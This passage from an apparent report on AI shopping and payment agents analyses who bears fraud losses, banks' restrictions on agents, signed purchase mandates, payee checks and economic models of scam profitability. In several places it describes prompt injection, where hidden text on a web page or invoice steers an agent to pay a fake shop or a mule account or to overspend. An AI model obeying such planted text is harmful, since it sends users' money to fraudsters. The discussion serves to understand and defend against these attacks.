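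| Australia | Any bank, phone company or online platform that failed in its duties | Parliament passed the framework in February 2025 |
| Singapore | Usually the customer, since the shared scheme covers only some phishing | In force since December 2024 |

The European agreement would also make online platforms repay banks if the platforms had been told about fraudulent content and left it up. Singapore's scheme applies when a phishing victim gives away login details and the thief makes the payment. The bank pays if it failed in its duties. If only the phone company failed in its duties, the phone company pays. If neither did, the customer bears the loss.

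Australia and Singapore tie a company's liability to specific failures. This gives customers more reason to be careful, but a company that has met every listed duty gains little from inventing a new precaution. Such rules may be easier to adapt to agents, though, because a regulator can, for example, require banks to check for mule accounts without first deciding whether a scammer deceived a person or a program.

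In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what customers lose to transfers they didn't authorise, but it doesn't generally cover transfers they were tricked into making. A Senate investigation found that in 2023 three large banks repaid only 12% of customers who reported such scams on Zelle, a payment network run by American banks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the British one, which covers the money lost in eligible claims, but the gap is far too large to be explained by different definitions alone.

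Under Regulation E, which implements the Act, if a customer gives someone the means to access an account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) says that sharing a password therefore transfers liability to the customer. A customer could object that an AI agent isn't a person, or that a fraudster who hijacks the agent never received permission. Even the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which lobbies for American banks, calls the law's application to agents uncertain.

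Who bears the loss also depends on the method of payment. American credit card law lets customers dispute a charge for goods that never arrive. The legal protection for debit cards mainly covers errors and unauthorised transfers, though card companies' own rules often allow disputes on debit cards as well. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney in New York wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions. That would cover an agent that spends $500 after the user allowed $100. But an agent that spends $80 on the requested shoes at a fake shop has followed its instructions, so the customer would need another way to recover the money.

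### Banks that lock agents out

A bank that fears liability can also refuse to deal with agents. In October, American banks began restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts, citing unauthorised transactions, security and liability, according to *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (International Business Times UK, 2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by late November, major banks were telling customers that they would bear the loss if their agent made a mistake or a criminal hacked it.

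Banning agents can cost more than the fraud it prevents. If an agent saves the owner in the invented example two minutes per invoice, worth 50p, a ban gives up that 50p to avoid an expected loss of 20p. The bank has little reason to count the time saved because the customer receives the benefit. The bank could instead allow agents and warn customers that they bear the loss, but that leaves the loss with the owner, who takes no precautions in the example because checking every invoice costs too much.

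Customers who share their bank password with an agent give it more power than it needs. A shopping errand may require only one card payment, but the password could let the agent see the whole account and move savings. Banks therefore have a reasonable security argument for restricting such access, even if they also want to avoid liability. Regulators are examining whether banks' policies on agents treat customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

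### Proving what the user authorised

Banks in Britain normally confirm an online payment with two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, so Pinsent Masons suggest that the user could instead give it a token, a digital pass that works only for a certain time and purpose.

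Card companies are building credentials for AI agents. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes the company's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop verify an agent's identity and purpose before accepting an order. This protects shops from criminals' programs that pose as customers' agents, but it doesn't by itself let the agent check whether the shop is honest.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, adds a signed record of what the user wanted. It relies on digital signatures, like the ones that DKIM adds to email. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, anyone can check it, and changing a single digit of the signed record makes the check fail. In the original version, a purchase made while the user was away worked roughly like this:

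1. The user asks for running shoes for up to £80 by Friday. The agent turns the request into an "intent mandate", a record of the item, the price limit and the expiry date, and the user signs it on a phone or other trusted device.
2. The agent finds a shop and shows it the mandate.
3. The shop prepares a basket and signs it, committing itself to the goods and the price.
4. The agent checks the basket against the mandate and goes ahead. If the shop isn't sure the basket is what the user meant, it can ask the user to approve it.
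5. The card network and the bank receive a separate record, which tells them that an AI agent made the purchase and whether the user was present.

When the user is present, they sign the final basket themselves. In a dispute, the signed records show what the user asked for and what the shop promised.

| Fraud | Do the signatures stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| A criminal's program poses as the user's agent | Yes, because it can't sign as the user |
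| Someone changes the price after the shop has signed | Yes |
| Hidden text tells the agent to spend £500 | Yes, if the bank or card network enforces the limit |
| Hidden text sends the agent to a fake shop charging £79 | No |
| The agent picks the same fake shop by mistake | No |
| A scammer persuades the user to sign | No |

A fake shop can sign a basket, just as a scammer's own domain can pass every email check. Visa expects criminals to build shops to fool agents, with prices far below normal. In ScamWorld, even fake shops designed for people often fooled the agents. Visa promises that customers won't be liable for unauthorised charges, which would help if the shop later misused the card details. But the original purchase was authorised, so the customer would have to dispute it on the grounds that the goods never arrived.

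Better records could make it harder for some victims to get their money back. In the invoice example, the owner's best argument may be that nobody can say exactly what the owner consented to. A signed mandate for "invoices below £1,000" would settle that question in the bank's favour. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that the main thing missing is proof of what users delegated. Such proof would resolve many disputes, but not the question of who should pay when a fraudster fools an agent that stayed within its authority. GLEIF has an interest in this argument, since identity systems like its own could supply the proof.

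Payment law may also be hard to apply to agents that behave inconsistently. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, asks how legal requirements for predictable payments can apply to AI systems that don't always respond the same way. Two users could sign identical mandates, and one's agent could pay a real shop while the other's pays a fake one.

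### Limits, payee checks and delays

Simpler controls would prevent the loss in RUSI's example. A payee check compares the name the payer gives with the name on the receiving account. The hidden text can change the account number but not the name on the mule's account, so the bank would report a mismatch unless the fraudster had an account in a similar name. After a mismatch, the agent has to stop, even if the invoice includes an explanation for the different name.

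A monthly limit on total payments to new payees works better than a limit on each payment, which a fraudster can get around by sending 20 invoices for £900 each. If a firm pays its regular suppliers and a few small new ones, a £500 limit on the new ones would cap the month's loss from redirected invoices at £500, without affecting the regular suppliers.

A delay gives a person time to step in. Suppose one payment in 50 goes to new bank details, and the agent holds only those until the owner has checked them. The owner's 25p check now costs an average of half a penny per payment. It still prevents 90% of the fraud, since every misdirected payment uses new details, so the expected loss falls from 20p to 2p. The check and the remaining loss total 2.5p per payment, half the total when the developer bore the loss. The owner is now the cheapest avoider, but only because the agent limits its holds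 to payments with new details.

Placing the whole loss on one party can leave the other with little reason to prevent fraud. A developer who bears none of the loss may never make the agent hold suspicious payments for approval, and a fully insured owner may approve held payments without looking. One solution is to make the developer liable if the agent lacks basic controls, and to leave part of the loss with an owner who overrides them. The law firm Pinsent Masons treats it as an open question whether the developer should be responsible when the weakness was in its software.

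The law firm Pinsent Masons counts four parties to a payment by an AI agent: the shop, the payment company, the developer of the model and the business that deploys it. David Tilbury, a lawyer at the firm, said there was no guidance on how to divide liability among them. It may be hard to hold a developer liable at all if its model is free for people to download and modify.

### The six banks' warning

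In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia published principles for shopping by AI agents. The banks warned that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protection, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They said customers liked the idea of the agents but didn't know whether they would be protected, or whom to turn to if they lost money to a scam.

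An agent may ask for card details and type them straight into a website, which gives them to a fraudster if the shop is fake. It may also steer the user towards a payment method with weaker protection. For example, an agent that pays by bank transfer to get a 2% discount could give up the user's right to dispute the purchase, which is a bad trade if the chance that the shop is fake exceeds about 2%.

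The banks want agents to identify themselves in every transaction. They also want clearer explanations of how agents make decisions, safeguards for customers' data, and systems that work together across companies. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment.

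All of this would help customers and also help banks show that someone else was at fault for a loss. UK Finance (2025) had already called for regulators to clarify liability and to consider the responsibility of technology companies. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but their argument has merit. A bank sees the payment request, while the company running the agent can see the web page, the user's instructions and often the agent's reasoning, in which the agent may have already identified the risk.

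The Reuters story in the Express Tribune includes no reply from AI or payment companies. But payment companies and financial technology firms were already working on their own standards when the banks published their principles, according to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026). Days earlier, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) had reported that Visa and Mastercard were releasing tools to manage the risks of agents and working with Ant International on a shared way to identify them.

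EMVCo, the body that sets technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for agents that pay by card. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains that the framework focuses on cases where an agent has to act on a user's wishes over time, and that EMVCo was still asking for comments. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone, so companies still have some time to agree on who pays for fraud before the question affects most shoppers.

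## What happens when both sides automate

Liability rules determine who bears the losses from a scam, but scammers run it only if they expect to make money. With a small change, the profit equation can cover a population where some people answer strangers themselves and others have an agent do it.

### A model with people and agents

Let s be the delegation share. A conversation with a person ends in payment with probability h, and one with a user's agent with probability a. As before, V is the payment, k is the share lost in cashing out and c is the cost of a conversation. Leaving out the cost of reaching targets,

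**Profit per conversation = [(1 − s) × h + s × a] × (1 − k) × V − c**

The part in square brackets is q, the overall share of conversations that end in payment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people pay in 0.1% of conversations and agents in 0.02%. Each payment is $100, of which the scammer keeps $50 after the cost of cashing out. The last column of the table swaps the two rates, so agents are easier to fool than people.

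| Delegation share | Revenue per conversation, people easier to fool | Revenue per conversation, agents easier to fool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 cents | 1 cent |
| 50% | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| 90% | 1.4 cents | 4.6 cents |
| 100% | 1 cent | 5 cents |

This scam never makes money if a human scammer runs it at a cost of 50 cents per conversation. If a machine runs it at one cent per conversation, it makes money until every target delegates, at which point it breaks even. At two cents, it stops making money once 75% of targets delegate.

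If agents are easier to fool than people, each person who starts using one makes the scam more profitable. In that case, a scam conversation that costs two cents loses money until more than 25% of targets use agents.

Nobody has measured h and a for the same scam. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested paid far more often, in 11% to 35% of runs, but they were already on a scam site with a task to complete. Most messages from strangers have nothing to do with what the user wants. Which of h and a is larger probably also varies between scams. An agent is unlikely to fall for a romance scam, but it may follow instructions in hidden text that a person would never see.

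The model also assumes that agents and people answer strangers equally often. If only 100 of 1,000 targets delegate, but their agents answer every message while one in 100 of the other targets replies, 100 agents and nine people would answer, so 92% of the conversations would be with agents. In the version where people are easier to fool, revenue per conversation would drop to 1.3 cents. Careful agents that answer everyone therefore waste the scammer's conversations, much like the decoys in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, while agents that ignore strangers protect only their own users.

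### When too many scammers share the same victims

A profit of a few cents per conversation may not last, because anyone with a cheap model can start a competing scam. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) analyzes this kind of competition by comparing phishing to fishing in open waters, where the fish are the money that people could be tricked out of. Each theft leaves less for other scammers, because the money is gone and its owner is likely to be more careful afterwards. The supply recovers only gradually.

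No scammer can keep others from going after the same targets, so new scammers keep arriving until the average return from scamming is no better than what they could earn doing something else. "Low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs," as Herley put it in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*.

More fishing increases the total catch at first, then reduces it as the stock runs down. The same reasoning applies to cheap scam conversations. This example again assumes a $100 payment and a 50% loss in cashing out. It also assumes that 1.2% of conversations end in payment when scams are rare, and that this rate falls by 0.1 percentage points for every million conversations a month. New scammers arrive until the average conversation just covers its cost.

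| Cost of a conversation | Conversations that end in payment | Conversations per month | Victims' losses per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | 1% | 2 million | $2.0 million |
| 30 cents | 0.6% | 6 million | $3.6 million |
| 10 cents | 0.2% | 10 million | $2.0 million |
| 1 cent | 0.02% | 11.8 million | $0.24 million |

When the cost falls from 50 to 30 cents, the success rate drops by 40%, but losses rise by 80% because there are three times as many conversations. Below 30 cents, people have to deal with even more scams, but the extra attempts lower the success rate so much that losses fall.

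Once scammers' profits fall to zero, their total takings equal their total spending. If the cost of a conversation falls from 50 cents to one cent and k stays the same, losses therefore rise only if the number of conversations grows more than fiftyfold.

Herley and Florêncio believed there was already so much phishing that making it cheaper would reduce the total stolen. Their evidence was a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, which left few untouched targets. This evidence is less convincing for scams that depend on long conversations. Most people have probably had a scam text, but far fewer have had weeks of patient attention in their own language from someone who has read their social media posts. The recent growth in reported losses also doesn't look like the result of too many scammers pursuing the same targets, unless the number of potential targets is growing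 too.

AI could enlarge the pool of potential victims by reaching people whom earlier scams didn't suit. If new stories doubled the starting success rate to 2.4% and each conversation cost 10 cents, losses would be $4.4 million a month instead of $2.0 million.

If overfishing has taken scammers past the peak, defenders who make conversations more expensive let the pool recover and increase losses. In the table, this happens when the cost goes back up from 10 to 30 cents. A careful user's agent doesn't have this side effect, because it lowers the success rate instead of raising the cost.

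Herley and Florêncio argue that scams can settle into an equilibrium even if they change quickly, because newcomers can use up an opportunity very fast. After news of the Klondike gold strike reached Seattle in July 1897, for example, more than 100,000 people set out within six months, and the gold was mostly gone by the summer of 1899. Newcomers may also keep coming after the profit is gone because they have heard stories of easy money, so a rise in scam messages may mean that scammers are struggling. At that point, experienced phishers can earn more by selling tools to beginners than by phishing.

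To check their theory, Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. Their estimate works out to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in one underground market. However, they multiplied the number of victims by the median loss of $200, which leaves out most of the money when a few people lose a lot. Using the same survey's average loss of $886 would give about $270 million.

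The theory also describes the average newcomer better than it describes a large syndicate. A syndicate with captive workers and its own launderers has lower costs than its competitors and can keep the difference as profit. If mule accounts are scarce, the people who control them can exclude others from part of the pool.

### People without agents

When potential targets delegate to AI agents, scams might become unprofitable, which would also protect people who don't use agents. Alternatively, people without agents might become the only targets worth pursuing.

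*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asks why so many careless internet users escape harm, such as people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker who tries everyone then gets into one account per million people. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they have to share that account. The attack loses money, so nobody bothers, and people who use their dog's name are safe because most others chose something else.

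In the same way, the two-cent scam in the first table stops when 75% of targets delegate to AI agents, even though each conversation with a person would still bring in five cents. Once it stops, the other 25% are safe from it without doing anything.

But this only works if the scammer can't tell people from agents. Suppose the scammer can recognise an agent after a few messages costing 0.1 cents, and then drops it. The scam then stays profitable until about 97% of targets delegate to agents. Florêncio and Herley's argument assumes that attackers can't afford to give targets individual attention, but AI makes that attention cheap. A model that reads someone's posts to find their dog's name can pick up their birthday, football team and cat's name at the same time.

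Attackers who give up on protected targets may also turn to unprotected ones. Ransbotham and Mitra, who studied attacks on software flaws, found that immediate publication of a flaw limits attacks on the clients of security firms, because the firms become more vigilant. They suggest that attackers may then concentrate on organisations without such protection, though they didn't measure this.

How much scammers would shift their effort to people without agents depends on what limits them. A compound with 300 workers has a fixed number of working hours. If 90% of targets have agents and the workers can drop them, they have up to ten times as many hours for each of the others. A scammer with cheap models has no such limit and already talks to everyone from whom they expect to make at least a few cents, so the number of other people with agents makes little difference to a person without one.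 Automation by scammers therefore weakens this displacement, although a shortage of mule accounts could still make them concentrate on the easiest targets.

The people still without agents may also be unusually easy to fool. If the last 10% without agents paid scammers twice as often as the average person, revenue at 90% delegation would be 1.9 cents per conversation instead of 1.4. Nobody knows yet who will be slow to adopt agents, or whether scammers would choose to target them.

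### What happens as both sides spend more

Military analysts have long asked whether attacking is easier than defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the answer changes when both sides increase their efforts. In two of their models, an invasion and a search for software flaws, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

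In the software model, a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender look for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If each side finds one flaw at random, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if both find all ten, the attacker has none.

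Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. They leave phishing for future work, but the conditions are easy to apply to fraud.

| Condition | Does it hold for fraud? |
| --- | --- |
| An attack fails wherever the defence is complete | Mostly, but no check can expose a fake shop that looks honest until the parcel doesn't arrive |
| With enough effort, defenders can cover every point | Unlikely for scam stories, more plausible for payments |
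| At lower levels of effort, attackers can find gaps | Yes |
| The whole attack succeeds only if some part of it does | Yes |

Missiles fired at a ship are probably an exception to the pattern, because the defender can't block every path with interceptors. If each interceptor hits its missile 90% of the time, then on average one missile gets through when ten are fired. If both sides fire ten times as many, an average of ten get through.

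Scam messages seem more like missiles than software flaws. If scammers send ten times as many messages, a filter that catches 95% of them lets through ten times as many, even if the defender can check every message. Scammers can also keep inventing stories, whereas the software model has a fixed number of flaws. Payments are easier to cover because there are far fewer ways to move money than to deceive someone. A bank that holds every large payment to a new account can stop scams even when their stories are new to it.

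Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This may apply to users' agents, because scammers and the companies that run the agents can test scams on the same model.

All of this assumes that defenders increase their efforts too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. Banks that don't bear the losses may not. Checking every payment also delays honest ones, which the software model doesn't account for.

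### When honest people send more messages too

AI agents make it easier for everyone to contact strangers. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make markets more efficient by doing the searching, haggling and paperwork that people find too tedious. But they also warn of congestion. If AI writes a tailored cover letter for every job, each applicant has good reason to apply everywhere, and the flood of applications makes it harder for employers to choose well.

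Congestion makes scams harder to filter. Someone with 200 honest conversations a year would get about five false alarms from Adnan and colleagues' detector, and about 54 if other people's agents raised that number to 2,000. Unless scams increase just as fast, finding each one also takes more work.

Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making contact harder again, for example by charging for posts or limiting listings. A fee of four cents per conversation would remove all the profit from the one-cent scam, even if no targets delegated to agents. If half of the targets used careful agents, two cents would be enough, and if 90% did, less than half a cent would be. Fees and careful agents therefore reinforce each other, at least against scams that take $100 at a time.

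Another response is to check that every account belongs to a different person. Shahidi and colleagues describe a system that does this by scanning people's irises. It could stop one scammer from posing as a thousand strangers, but only if most people used it. Even then, a scam compound with 300 captive workers could register an account for each of them.

### The case for each side

Scammers have an advantage because they can try hundreds of stories and keep the few that work. They can also pursue people who weren't worth the trouble before. Herley (2010) argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attacks requiring effort for each person would reach only a tiny fraction of users, because most don't have enough money to justify the effort. When an AI agent can do that work for a cent, almost everyone has enough money to make an attack profitable.

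But such thin margins are easy to destroy. At 90% delegation, the one-cent scam makes 0.4 cents in profit per conversation, so an account that costs $70 has to last for 17,500 conversations to pay for itself. With the same success rates but a payment of $10,000, the account pays for itself after about 50 conversations.

Defenders can point out that predictions of disaster often assume only the attacker will adapt. A forum post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance*, gives the example of accurate long-range rifles. They made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but predicting many more assassinations would have been wrong because bodyguards changed their methods too. Scammers also still face practical limits. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists delays in communication and the need for believable personas and access to message-delivery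 infrastructure.

Users' agents can also improve. If an update made them ten times harder to fool, cutting *a* from 0.02% to 0.002%, the one-cent scam would stop making money once 82% of targets delegated.

But scammers' models improve too. If the cost of a conversation also fell tenfold, to 0.1 cents, the scam would again make money until everyone delegated, and defenders would have to rely on scammers' other costs, such as accounts and fees. The cheapest models in Squire's marketplace test already cost about 0.1 cents for a short conversation.

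People may also delegate least in the scams that cause the largest losses. They might let an agent order shoes, but someone who thinks they have found a partner will want to write their own messages. In romance scams, s could stay close to zero even if nearly everyone used a shopping agent. An agent with access to the bank account might still flag the payment, but its user could overrule it, just as the 82-year-old woman with £475,000 kept trying to get around her bank.
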